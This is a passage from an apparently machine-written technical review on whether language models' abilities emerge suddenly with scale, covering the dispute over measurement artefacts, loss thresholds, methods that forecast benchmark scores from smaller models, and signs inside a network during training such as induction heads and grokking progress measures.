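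Better methods can also lower the scale an ability requires. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model scored near chance, while a smaller model, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, did better. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data was one reason. Training models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions began to help at only 40 million parameters. The critical scales in Wei and colleagues' list are those at which particular models succeeded, so a forecaster should expect later models to need less.

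"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" took its general idea of emergence from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who argued in 2022 that increases in quantity often produce differences in kind. One of his examples was the critical mass of uranium, the same idea as Turing's atomic pile. In AI, he pointed to statistical machine translation, an idea from 1949 that IBM made work only in the late 1980s, once storage was cheap enough to hold the training text. More compute later made deep neural networks practical, and larger language models made few-shot prompting possible. Steinhardt concluded that extrapolating trends partly undermines itself, because breaks in trends are themselves a trend to extrapolate.

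He expected such breaks to become more frequent, since his four main examples dated from about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, but he acknowledged that the list probably favoured recent events. Four hand-picked dates can't establish a rate. The examples also differ in how predictable they were. Someone who knew how much text a translation system needed could have projected the price of storing it, but nobody knew what few-shot prompting required until a model could do it.

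### The measurement objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the reported jumps came from how researchers marked the answers. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p, and that p rises smoothly as the model grows. If an answer has n tokens and the marker accepts it only when all of them are right, the score is about

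p^n,

assuming that errors are independent. A graded measure counts the wrong tokens instead, of which there are n(1 − p) on average. For answers of 30 tokens, the two measures look very different:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Right answers expected in a test of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 6 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 3 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 | 43 |
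| 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 | 148 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first model to the last. Someone who saw only the whole-answer scores for the same answers would conclude that the first model can't do the task and the last one usually can.

A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. The model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 questions. With 10,000 questions, it would get about 12 right. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers train few very large models, so the points on the chart are far apart just where the score rises. The GPT-3 family, for example, had no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Chance differences between training runs also make the trend harder to see.

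The formula also predicts the order in which abilities appear. If the loss per token falls as C^(−a), the chance of getting all n tokens of an answer right is e^(−nkC^(−a)) for some constant k. This chance depends only on C divided by n^(1/a), so on a plot of it against the logarithm of compute, a longer answer shifts the curve to larger models without making it steeper. GPT-3's addition scores fit this pattern. It got all the two-digit problems right, 80% of the three-digit ones, about 25% of the four-digit ones and about 10% of the five-digit ones.

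Multiple-choice tests also hide progress. An answer usually scores 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, the score stays at 0 as the correct option's probability rises from 10% to 49%, then changes to 1 when it reaches 51%. The average score jumps only if many questions cross that threshold at about the same model size; otherwise it rises gradually.

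In the first of three tests of their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave four models from the GPT-3 family two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact marking, scores jumped suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they instead counted the edits needed to correct each answer, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly. They also generated extra test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance under exact marking, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

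"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of these appeared under just two of the benchmark's 39 preferred measures, exact matching and multiple-choice marking. That figure would mean more alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two measures, because common measures will account for many jumps whatever the cause. The paper also tested LaMDA, whose outputs were available. The jumps disappeared when multiple-choice marking was replaced with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options. This test avoids the problem with the 92% figure because it compares two measures on the same tasks.

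In the last set of experiments, the researchers deliberately made abilities appear suddenly in image models, where nobody had reported this happening. One group of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, with an average error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the photographs whose error was below a fixed limit, the networks seemed to gain the ability abruptly. Other networks became steadily more accurate at recognising handwritten characters, but the improvement seemed sudden when the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a series right.

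"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) also warned that when researchers search through many results, some will show a jump by chance alone. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 measures for each and about ten families of models, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations. The paper argued that the reported emergent abilities were probably products of the analysis, but it did not claim that language models can't have such abilities.

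Their arithmetic also applies to GPT-3's best-known jump. If a three-digit answer is treated as three independent digits, a score of 8% means that about 43% of the digits are right, and a score of 80% means about 93%. Exact marking therefore exaggerated the jump, but accuracy per digit still more than doubled in a step that should have lowered the general loss by about 12%. A graded score for arithmetic may rise smoothly, but the scaling law for general loss does not predict its curve.

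### Abilities below a critical loss

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it fell in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought all-or-nothing marking was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Multiple-choice marking explains some of those jumps, but it remained unclear whether any would still appear under a graded measure.

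Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found some abilities that do appear suddenly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same design and mixture of training text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. Models with the same pretraining loss got nearly the same scores, whether they reached that loss by being larger or by training longer.

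On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed. Those four were MMLU and C-Eval, which consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K and its Chinese translation, which consist of mathematical word problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters began to improve at the same loss as one with 32 billion. In Wei and colleagues' list, by contrast, GPT-3 rises above chance on MMLU only at 175 billion parameters.

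Du and colleagues then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two graded measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but it was still no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options a probability of 25%. A model can move towards 0.75 by spreading its probabilities more evenly, without learning anything about the questions. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement in Schaeffer and colleagues' test could have come from this, though results from Du and colleagues' models can't show whether it did.

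The question format doesn't seem to explain the threshold either. RACE, a reading test, is also multiple-choice, but its scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues think difficulty explains the difference, since RACE supplies a passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from high school, college and professional courses.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" proposes redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. The scores changed direction at a loss of 2.2, which is a real threshold, but they did not jump there. The paper used graded measures on only two of its four benchmarks.

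Knowing the critical loss for an ability would be very useful to a forecaster, because scaling laws can be used to estimate the compute needed to reach a given loss. But a small change in the critical loss greatly changes that estimate. With loss falling as C^(−0.050), reaching a loss 5% lower than expected takes almost three times as much compute, and reaching one 10% lower takes about eight times as much. The threshold of 2.2 also can't be applied to another developer's models, because loss depends on the training text and how it is divided into tokens. And a threshold can't be located until at least one model has passed it, as some of Du and colleagues' models had. They caution that larger models may not bring new thresholds.

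Other researchers report jumps while a single model is training, in graded measures that don't depend on marking answers right or wrong. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several statistics of a model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. Because these jumps occur during training, they don't show that a larger model will suddenly gain an ability that a smaller one lacks.

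### When only the whole answer counts

A sum with three correct digits out of four may be worse than no answer, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Exact marking is therefore the fairer test for these uses, and the jump in the score corresponds to a jump in usefulness. This doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who asked whether the model itself had changed abruptly.

The accuracy a model needs depends on how it is used. If a user can check answers easily, as a programmer can by running tests, a model that gets 21% of its answers right may be valuable, because ten independent attempts would include at least one correct answer 91% of the time. A user who can't check may need 99% of answers to be right. If each answer is 30 tokens long, that allows about one error in 3,000 tokens.

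Raising the share of whole answers that are correct from 4% to 74%, the part of the curve that looks like a sudden jump, requires a tenfold reduction in errors per token. Raising it from 74% to 99% requires a further thirtyfold reduction. A model can therefore seem to have an ability long before anyone can rely on its answers without checking them. A forecaster could use the graded measure to track progress and the whole-answer score to set the requirement.

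### Emergence in complexity science

Scientists who study complex systems used the word "emergence" long before AI researchers did, and with a different meaning. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that a sharp rise in a score is not enough to justify the term. They say a system has emergent properties when a new and much simpler description can predict its behaviour without the details of its parts, whether or not the properties appeared abruptly. For example, an engineer can use water's pressure and density to predict how it flows, without tracking individual molecules. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a survey of the idea across the sciences, also treats novelty as its defining feature. He writes that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence.

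The comparison with phase transitions is also imperfect. A physicist can freeze water by changing one quantity, the temperature, and observe two distinct phases. The "scale" of a language model combines billions of parameters with an enormous and varied body of text, and it is unclear what the phases would be. Training also adjusts each parameter individually to fit human writing, while water molecules freeze without any such adjustment. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell compare a sudden ability to a program that works only when its last piece is in place, a jump in performance that nobody would call emergent.

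They would accept evidence from inside the network, such as a compact internal model that the network actually uses to solve problems. One candidate comes from a small network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. But a later study described that representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network relied on it was weak. They also distinguish capability from intelligence, which they see as solving many problems by reusing a few ideas. A calculator is highly capable at arithmetic but is not intelligent in this sense.

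Their criticism doesn't change the scores. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release still needs to know that it can suddenly do something new, whatever that is called. But the criticism does mean that a jump in a benchmark score is not by itself evidence that the network has reorganised, so the theory of phase transitions may not apply.

### Agreements and open disputes

Both sides accept that pretraining loss falls smoothly with scale, that exact-match scoring can hide progress in small models, and that GPT-3 could do sums that smaller models almost always got wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues objected to calling an ability unpredictable when a different measure would have let researchers predict it. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, they never said researchers should stop using all-or-nothing measures.

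Researchers still disagree partly over what "emergent" means. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a yes-or-no measure but rises continuously under a finer one. It can under Wei and colleagues' definition, because small models score at chance and large ones don't. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this kind of emergence a mirage created by the choice of measure.

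For forecasting, the more important dispute is whether a graded measure gives usable warning. A curve that looks smooth once all the models have been trained may still be hard to predict from the small models alone. In the six BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, the loss on correct answers was already improving while scores were flat, but they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would rise. Du and colleagues' two exam benchmarks are harder still to forecast, because even the graded measures showed no real improvement before the threshold. Later researchers have tried to forecast performance from weaker models' graded scores, with mixed success.

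*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Sharp changes also appear in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal representations during training. According to the review, it is still unclear which changes in behaviour come from a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

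## Forecasting an ability from weaker models, 2023 to 2026

A developer who wants to know what its next model will be able to do usually has only smaller models to test. If they all score zero, the developer has no trend to extend. If they score slightly above zero, the trend depends mostly on luck. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions, a model trained with 10^20 FLOP gets one right and a model trained with 10^21 FLOP gets two. An S-shaped logistic curve through those points predicts a score of 1.6% at 10^24 FLOP. If the second model happens to get four right, the curve predicts 21%.

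### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also tried to predict results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems graded automatically by running the answers.

OpenAI took many answers to each problem from each small model and measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It then averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems and fitted the formula

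−(average log pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where C is training compute and α and k are constants. This has the same form as the formula for the chance of getting every token of an answer right. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the left-hand side by the same factor. If the pass rate on a problem goes from 1% to 5% with ten times the compute, the formula gives 14%, 28% and 44% for the next three tenfold increases.

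OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It had sorted the problems into six groups by how hard smaller models found them, and it published the result for the third-easiest group. There, the prediction, based on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, was very close to the actual pass rate. Predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

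The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would show. For the rest, OpenAI was predicting how much better GPT-4 would be at something its small models could already do occasionally. Nobody outside the company can repeat the forecast, because OpenAI did not disclose how much compute GPT-4 took. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, models had got worse at a task called Hindsight Neglect as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

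### Measuring very small pass rates

A model that succeeds once in 50,000 attempts scores zero on any ordinary test. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such low rates by having a model answer the same question repeatedly until it had given one or two correct answers or made 100,000 attempts. They estimated the pass rate by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of attempts.

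Researchers trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller models in each series to predict the performance of the largest. Performance improves at a different rate on questions that are easy for a small model than on hard ones, so they fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the results. For the largest model in the first series, they predicted a pass rate of 5.987% on HumanEval and measured 5.990%. This was the most accurate of four forecasts. The least accurate, for a task of naming a film from a row of emoji, was 19% too high.

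These forecasts covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and trained on proportionally more text, so training it took only about 2.6 times the compute. The method also takes a lot of compute, because detecting a pass rate of one in 50,000 takes 50,000 attempts per question on average. It doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement.

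Some abilities remained hard to predict even with these measurements. Hu, Liu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, such as an odd way of writing dates. On five, the pass rate grew increasingly faster than the formula predicted. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few data points to tell.

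Hu, Liu and colleagues proved that if each step of a task follows the formula, performance on the whole task improves quickly while the easy steps improve, then slows to the pace of the hardest step. This contradicts the common suggestion that abilities appear suddenly because a task takes several steps. The researchers think it more likely that a model contains several mechanisms that can solve the same question, and that one of them improves faster with size and eventually takes over. Their curves for this idea fit the data well, but they had not looked for the mechanisms. If they are right, the small models' pass rates mostly reflect a mechanism that the large model will no longer depend on.

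### From compute to loss to score

Other forecasters predict a score from compute in two steps. They first fit a curve that predicts a model's loss on the correct answer, which falls as the model gives that answer more probability. They then fit a second curve, usually logistic, that converts the loss into a score. Meta used this method to forecast multiple-choice scores for its Llama 3 models, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

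The probability of the correct answer often rises in small models whose scores are still flat, so forecasters can fit a curve to it. The second curve can come from different models than the first, which helps a developer whose own small models all score near chance.

The weakness is that an error in the first step can grow in the second. Suppose that near the middle of the logistic curve, a fall of 0.05 in loss raises the score from 50% to 73%. A loss forecast that is off by 0.05, which would be a respectable result, then misses the score by 23 points.

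### Placing public models on one scale

A single family of models seldom has more than five sizes, which is too few to show whether a score jumps or climbs steeply. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got more data points by combining 77 public models from 21 families. They couldn't simply plot scores against compute, because models in some families are much more capable than models in others trained with the same compute.

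Ruan and colleagues collected each model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and looked for a few combinations of these scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Within each family of models, the score on the first combination rose linearly with the logarithm of the model's compute. They then fitted a logistic curve to predict a model's score on a new task from its three combined scores.

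They tested this on tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For these two, they fitted the curve to 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The scores followed smooth curves, and the forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts from compute alone. For arithmetic, they had to exclude more models from the fit because many of the 47 already had close to perfect scores.

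In May 2024 they published their fitted curves. That September they checked the curves against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, then among the most capable open models, and the predictions held up. Few other forecasts in this field have been tested on models that did not exist when the curves were fitted.

But the method requires a model's own scores on the standard tests. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for AI agents using both data from weaker models and GPT-4's own results in mathematics, programming and other areas. Someone who wants a forecast before training a model has to predict its standard test scores first. The method also requires some models to score at least slightly above chance on the new task.

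### Fine-tuning a small model first

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that the more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. To forecast when an ability will appear, they measured how much stronger a model must be as the number of examples shrinks, then extended the trend to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

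They described a model's score as flat until its pretraining loss L falls to a critical value E, and rising in a straight line after that:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

The critical value depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + c.

A, B, k, a and c are constants that they fitted to all the results together. Their data came from OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including copies saved partway through training. They fitted the formula only to the 3-billion-parameter models, almost all of which scored near chance without fine-tuning. They used the larger models to check where each ability actually appeared.

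The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks they tried. They then removed the strongest of the 3-billion-parameter copies one by one to see how early they could have made the forecast. The forecast still worked on MMLU's exam questions with models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability, and on GSM8K's mathematical word problems with 3.9 times less. The figure was only 2.3 for the grammar test and 1.9 for the common sense test.

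Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as a success if it fell within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a generous margin. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, lowering a loss near 2 by 0.1 takes almost three times the compute. A successful forecast could therefore be off by nearly as much as how far ahead it was predicting, though most errors were smaller when the forecasts used all the data.

They also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The three Llama 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of its problems. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuned versions to estimate that the ability would appear in a Llama 2 model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this because Meta never released one that large.

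It is unclear why fine-tuning works. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused anyway, or it may bring out an ability that the small model already has but doesn't use. If it brings out an existing ability, fine-tuning would be a good test of what a model can be made to do, but there would be less reason to trust the extrapolation to larger models.

### How often the forecasts work

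Most of these methods come from researchers who showed them working on tasks they had chosen themselves. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined an earlier set of 46 tasks and sorted them by how scores changed as pretraining loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

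The choice of validation data, the text on which researchers measure loss, could reverse a result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to gain the ability sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to gain it sooner when loss was measured on computer code. C4 is mostly ordinary web pages, while RedPajama includes a good deal of code, so a model trained on C4 probably has a high loss on code even if it handles conversation well.

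Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Even a clean S-shaped curve counted as irregular, so the 39% is not the share of abilities that anyone can forecast. Some of the irregularity also came from the experiments. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models because their losses were all similar, but it did show one in another group with a wider range of losses. Still, a forecaster who has only small models can't tell whether a given task is one of the predictable ones.

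In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far ahead they could forecast a model's performance. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and hindcast the largest model's results on mathematical problems from models trained with successively less compute. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. When the fit included only models below that level, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

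They got steadier constants by using the probability a model gives to a worked solution instead of its compute. The constants stayed about the same even when the best model in the fit had 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the steadier constants didn't make the forecasts more accurate overall. The fits could also give misleading long-range forecasts. For a single attempt at each GSM8K problem, the fitted curve levelled off at a score of about 13%, while OpenAI had already reported 92% for GPT-4, though GPT-4's training data included part of the benchmark's training set.

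Some later results are more encouraging. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a formula like OpenAI's directly to the overall score on each of 12 benchmarks, after subtracting the score expected from guessing. This direct forecast missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. But the largest model used only 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. The fit also excluded models that scored less than five points above chance, so the results show only that the formula is good at extending a trend that has already begun.

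In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), including all three researchers who found the 39%, used a small neural network instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on the records of 144 training runs to predict the rest of a new run from the first fifth. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves, even though they gave the logistic curves the true future loss. It also worked on model families absent from its training data. The network takes in the probabilities a model gives to 256,000 pieces of text, but a version without them did nearly as well on several tasks, so much of the advantage came from the run's earlier scores, which don't help when they are all zero.

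Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a better way to forecast an ability from models that fail at the task. They gave each model an expert's solution and recorded, at every token, how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain it was. A model that can't solve a problem may still rank the right next step highly when given the steps before it. Combinations of these measurements predicted scores later in training, over an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of other methods.

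### Hinted scaling laws

In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford also used worked solutions, but to make the benchmark itself easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), they gave a model some help with each question, measured how its score changed with the amount of help, and used this to estimate how a larger model would do without help. They tried three kinds of hint, each with an adjustable level H.

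In truncation, the model sees the first part of a correct solution and has to finish it. H is the fraction it sees, and the researchers reword the solution so that it never states the answer. In masking, the model sees the whole solution with some words blanked out at random, and H is the fraction left visible. In logit mixing, a stronger model, the teacher, helps choose each token. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting these scores to probabilities. The researchers add H times the teacher's logits to the model's own, so the model works alone at H = 0, and the teacher largely determines each token when H is high.

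Scores rose smoothly with H, even for models that scored almost zero without help, and more help had much the same effect as more compute. The researchers therefore put both in one formula:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β1C + β2H + β3)),

where C is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic curve. A is the highest score the curve can reach and B the lowest. F is a floor for models too weak to show any progress. They fit all six constants to the small models' scores at every hint level, then set H to zero and C to the size of the large model.

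The formula restores a trend because compute and hints add together inside the logistic curve. An invented example with β1 = 2, β2 = 4, a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100% shows how:

| Training compute | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Half a unit of hint improves the score as much as a tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster who has only the two smallest models would learn little from their scores without hints, which are close to zero and hard to measure. With full hints, the same models score 12% and 50%, which clearly shows the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. Applying that effect three times to the smallest model without a hint gives a forecast of 50% at 10^23 FLOP.

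This works only if the help interacts with the model's ability. The researchers also tried giving the model the right answer to a random share of the questions. That raises every score but adds no information about how the models differ, and it produced worse forecasts than real hints did.

The main test used Delphi, a series of open models trained in the same way with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. The largest model scores 25.9% on GSM8K, while models below 10^22 FLOP score 2% or less. Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing to predict the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points, using only models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

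Truncation and masking are easier to use because they need no teacher. The researchers averaged the two forecasts and tested the result on Delphi and on four families of finished models from Alibaba and Google. The benchmarks were GSM8K, the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law.

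The standard law is a weak baseline here, though. In one case, fitted to two small models, it predicted nearly 100% on AIME for a larger model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast missed by only 3 points, compared with about 88 for the standard law, but a guess of zero would have missed by only 12. The average also hides large errors that partly cancelled. On Delphi, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low for models more than ten times larger, and truncation gave forecasts that were much too high. These errors may not cancel on another benchmark.

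Logit mixing was more accurate but harder to set up. The teacher has to divide text into the same tokens as the model, and for the finished families the researchers had to use a teacher from the same family, which gave poor forecasts. The result on Delphi also depended on training most sizes three times from different random starting points and averaging the scores. With one run of each size, the average error over nine forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. All of these forecasts were hindcasts, and only the Delphi series was designed for studying scale.

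How much warning a method can give is limited by the increase in compute over which it was tested. The last column below shows how long the largest models' training compute would take to increase by that much if it grew fivefold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimates for recent years.

| Study | Tested step in compute | Time to grow that much |
|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues, common sense | 1.9 times | 5 months |
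| Snell and colleagues, MMLU | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 6.7 times | 14 months |
| Patel, Reddy and colleagues | 18 times | 22 months |
| Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues | About 100 times | 2.9 years |
| OpenAI, HumanEval | 1,000 times | 4.3 years |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, Delphi | 1,000 times | 4.3 years |

### What the methods leave out

These forecasts all need a list of questions and a rule for marking the answers, and those that use hints also need a correct solution to each question. They can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test, as was the case with GPT-3's chain-of-thought reasoning. Van Adrichem and colleagues also expect suitable questions to become scarcer, because it is increasingly hard to write problems that people can verify and the best models can't already solve.

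Most of the methods also predict what a model can do straight after pretraining, but the public uses models that have had much more training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how much difference this makes in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used thousands of public models to work out the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. Before any further training, models were close to that score on tests of knowledge but far below it on hard mathematics and on following instructions.

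On four of six benchmarks, a limit fitted to one period's models still held for the next period's. In mathematics the limit kept rising, so models with the same pretraining compute scored higher as developers improved the later stages of training. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training could raise any of the limits, and that forecasters would find out when new models began to exceed them.

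OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was a jump of this kind. It averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. A curve fitted to earlier models' pretraining compute did not account for the effect of this training.

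Forecasters can sometimes allow for the effect of a technique that already exists. Ruan and colleagues measured how much weaker models gained from writing out their reasoning and predicted the gain for stronger ones fairly well. Tool use and long tasks are harder to forecast. An agent that works for hours has to combine many skills, and Snell and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning a small model on such work would reveal much. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying the first part of a successful attempt as a hint and letting the agent finish it, but they have not tried this.

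## Warning signs inside a network during training, 2022 to 2026

Developers can use smaller models to estimate a large model's abilities before training it. During training, they can also examine the large model itself, because the training software regularly saves copies of its parameters, called checkpoints. In several cases, researchers have found that the part of a network an ability depends on forms before the ability shows in any score. Measuring that part during training could therefore give developers early warning of the ability.

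### How a network learns to copy

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Most layers contain several attention heads. For each token in a text, an attention head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, and brings in information from them in proportion to the weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern. Without attention heads, a transformer would have to predict the next token from the current one alone.

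Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the same text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to each word a record of the word before it, so "Dursley" carries a record of "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head gives most weight to the word with that record and copies that word, "Dursley". This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

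Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much a model gained from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. At first the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to about 0.4, where it stayed in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a small bump. The models also began to make a new kind of mistake. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", for example, they wrongly predicted "Dursley" at the first mention of "Mrs Potter".

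Models with one layer never formed induction heads and gained little from earlier text. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could use the previous token directly, one-layer models also began to benefit from earlier text, and deeper models did so sooner in training. For large models, the evidence is mostly that induction heads form at the same time as this benefit appears, and the researchers had only 15 checkpoints to compare.

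An induction head gives little warning because it forms at almost the same time as the ability it supports. Previous-token heads are a more useful warning sign. Kendiukhov (2025) reports in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that they develop first and that induction heads then build on them.

### Grokking and progress measures

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to solve new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. The main network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly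 100%.

The researchers worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle, as a clock face does, and combines the angles of the two numbers a and b using standard trigonometry. For each possible answer c, it computes

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The frequency w sets how far the angle turns for each step of one. The network adds up the results for five frequencies. A wrong answer may score well at one of them but not at all five, so the correct answer stands out.

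This let them measure how much of the method a half-trained network already had. They call such a quantity, which changes smoothly and moves before the score does, a progress measure. For "restricted loss", they kept only the parts of the output that use the five frequencies and measured the error. For "excluded loss", they removed those parts and measured the error on the training pairs. Removing them raises the error only a little if the network has memorised its answers, but a lot if it relies on angles.

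| Passes through the data | Internal measures | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: the network memorises | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400: the angle method forms | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000: the memorised answers disappear | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

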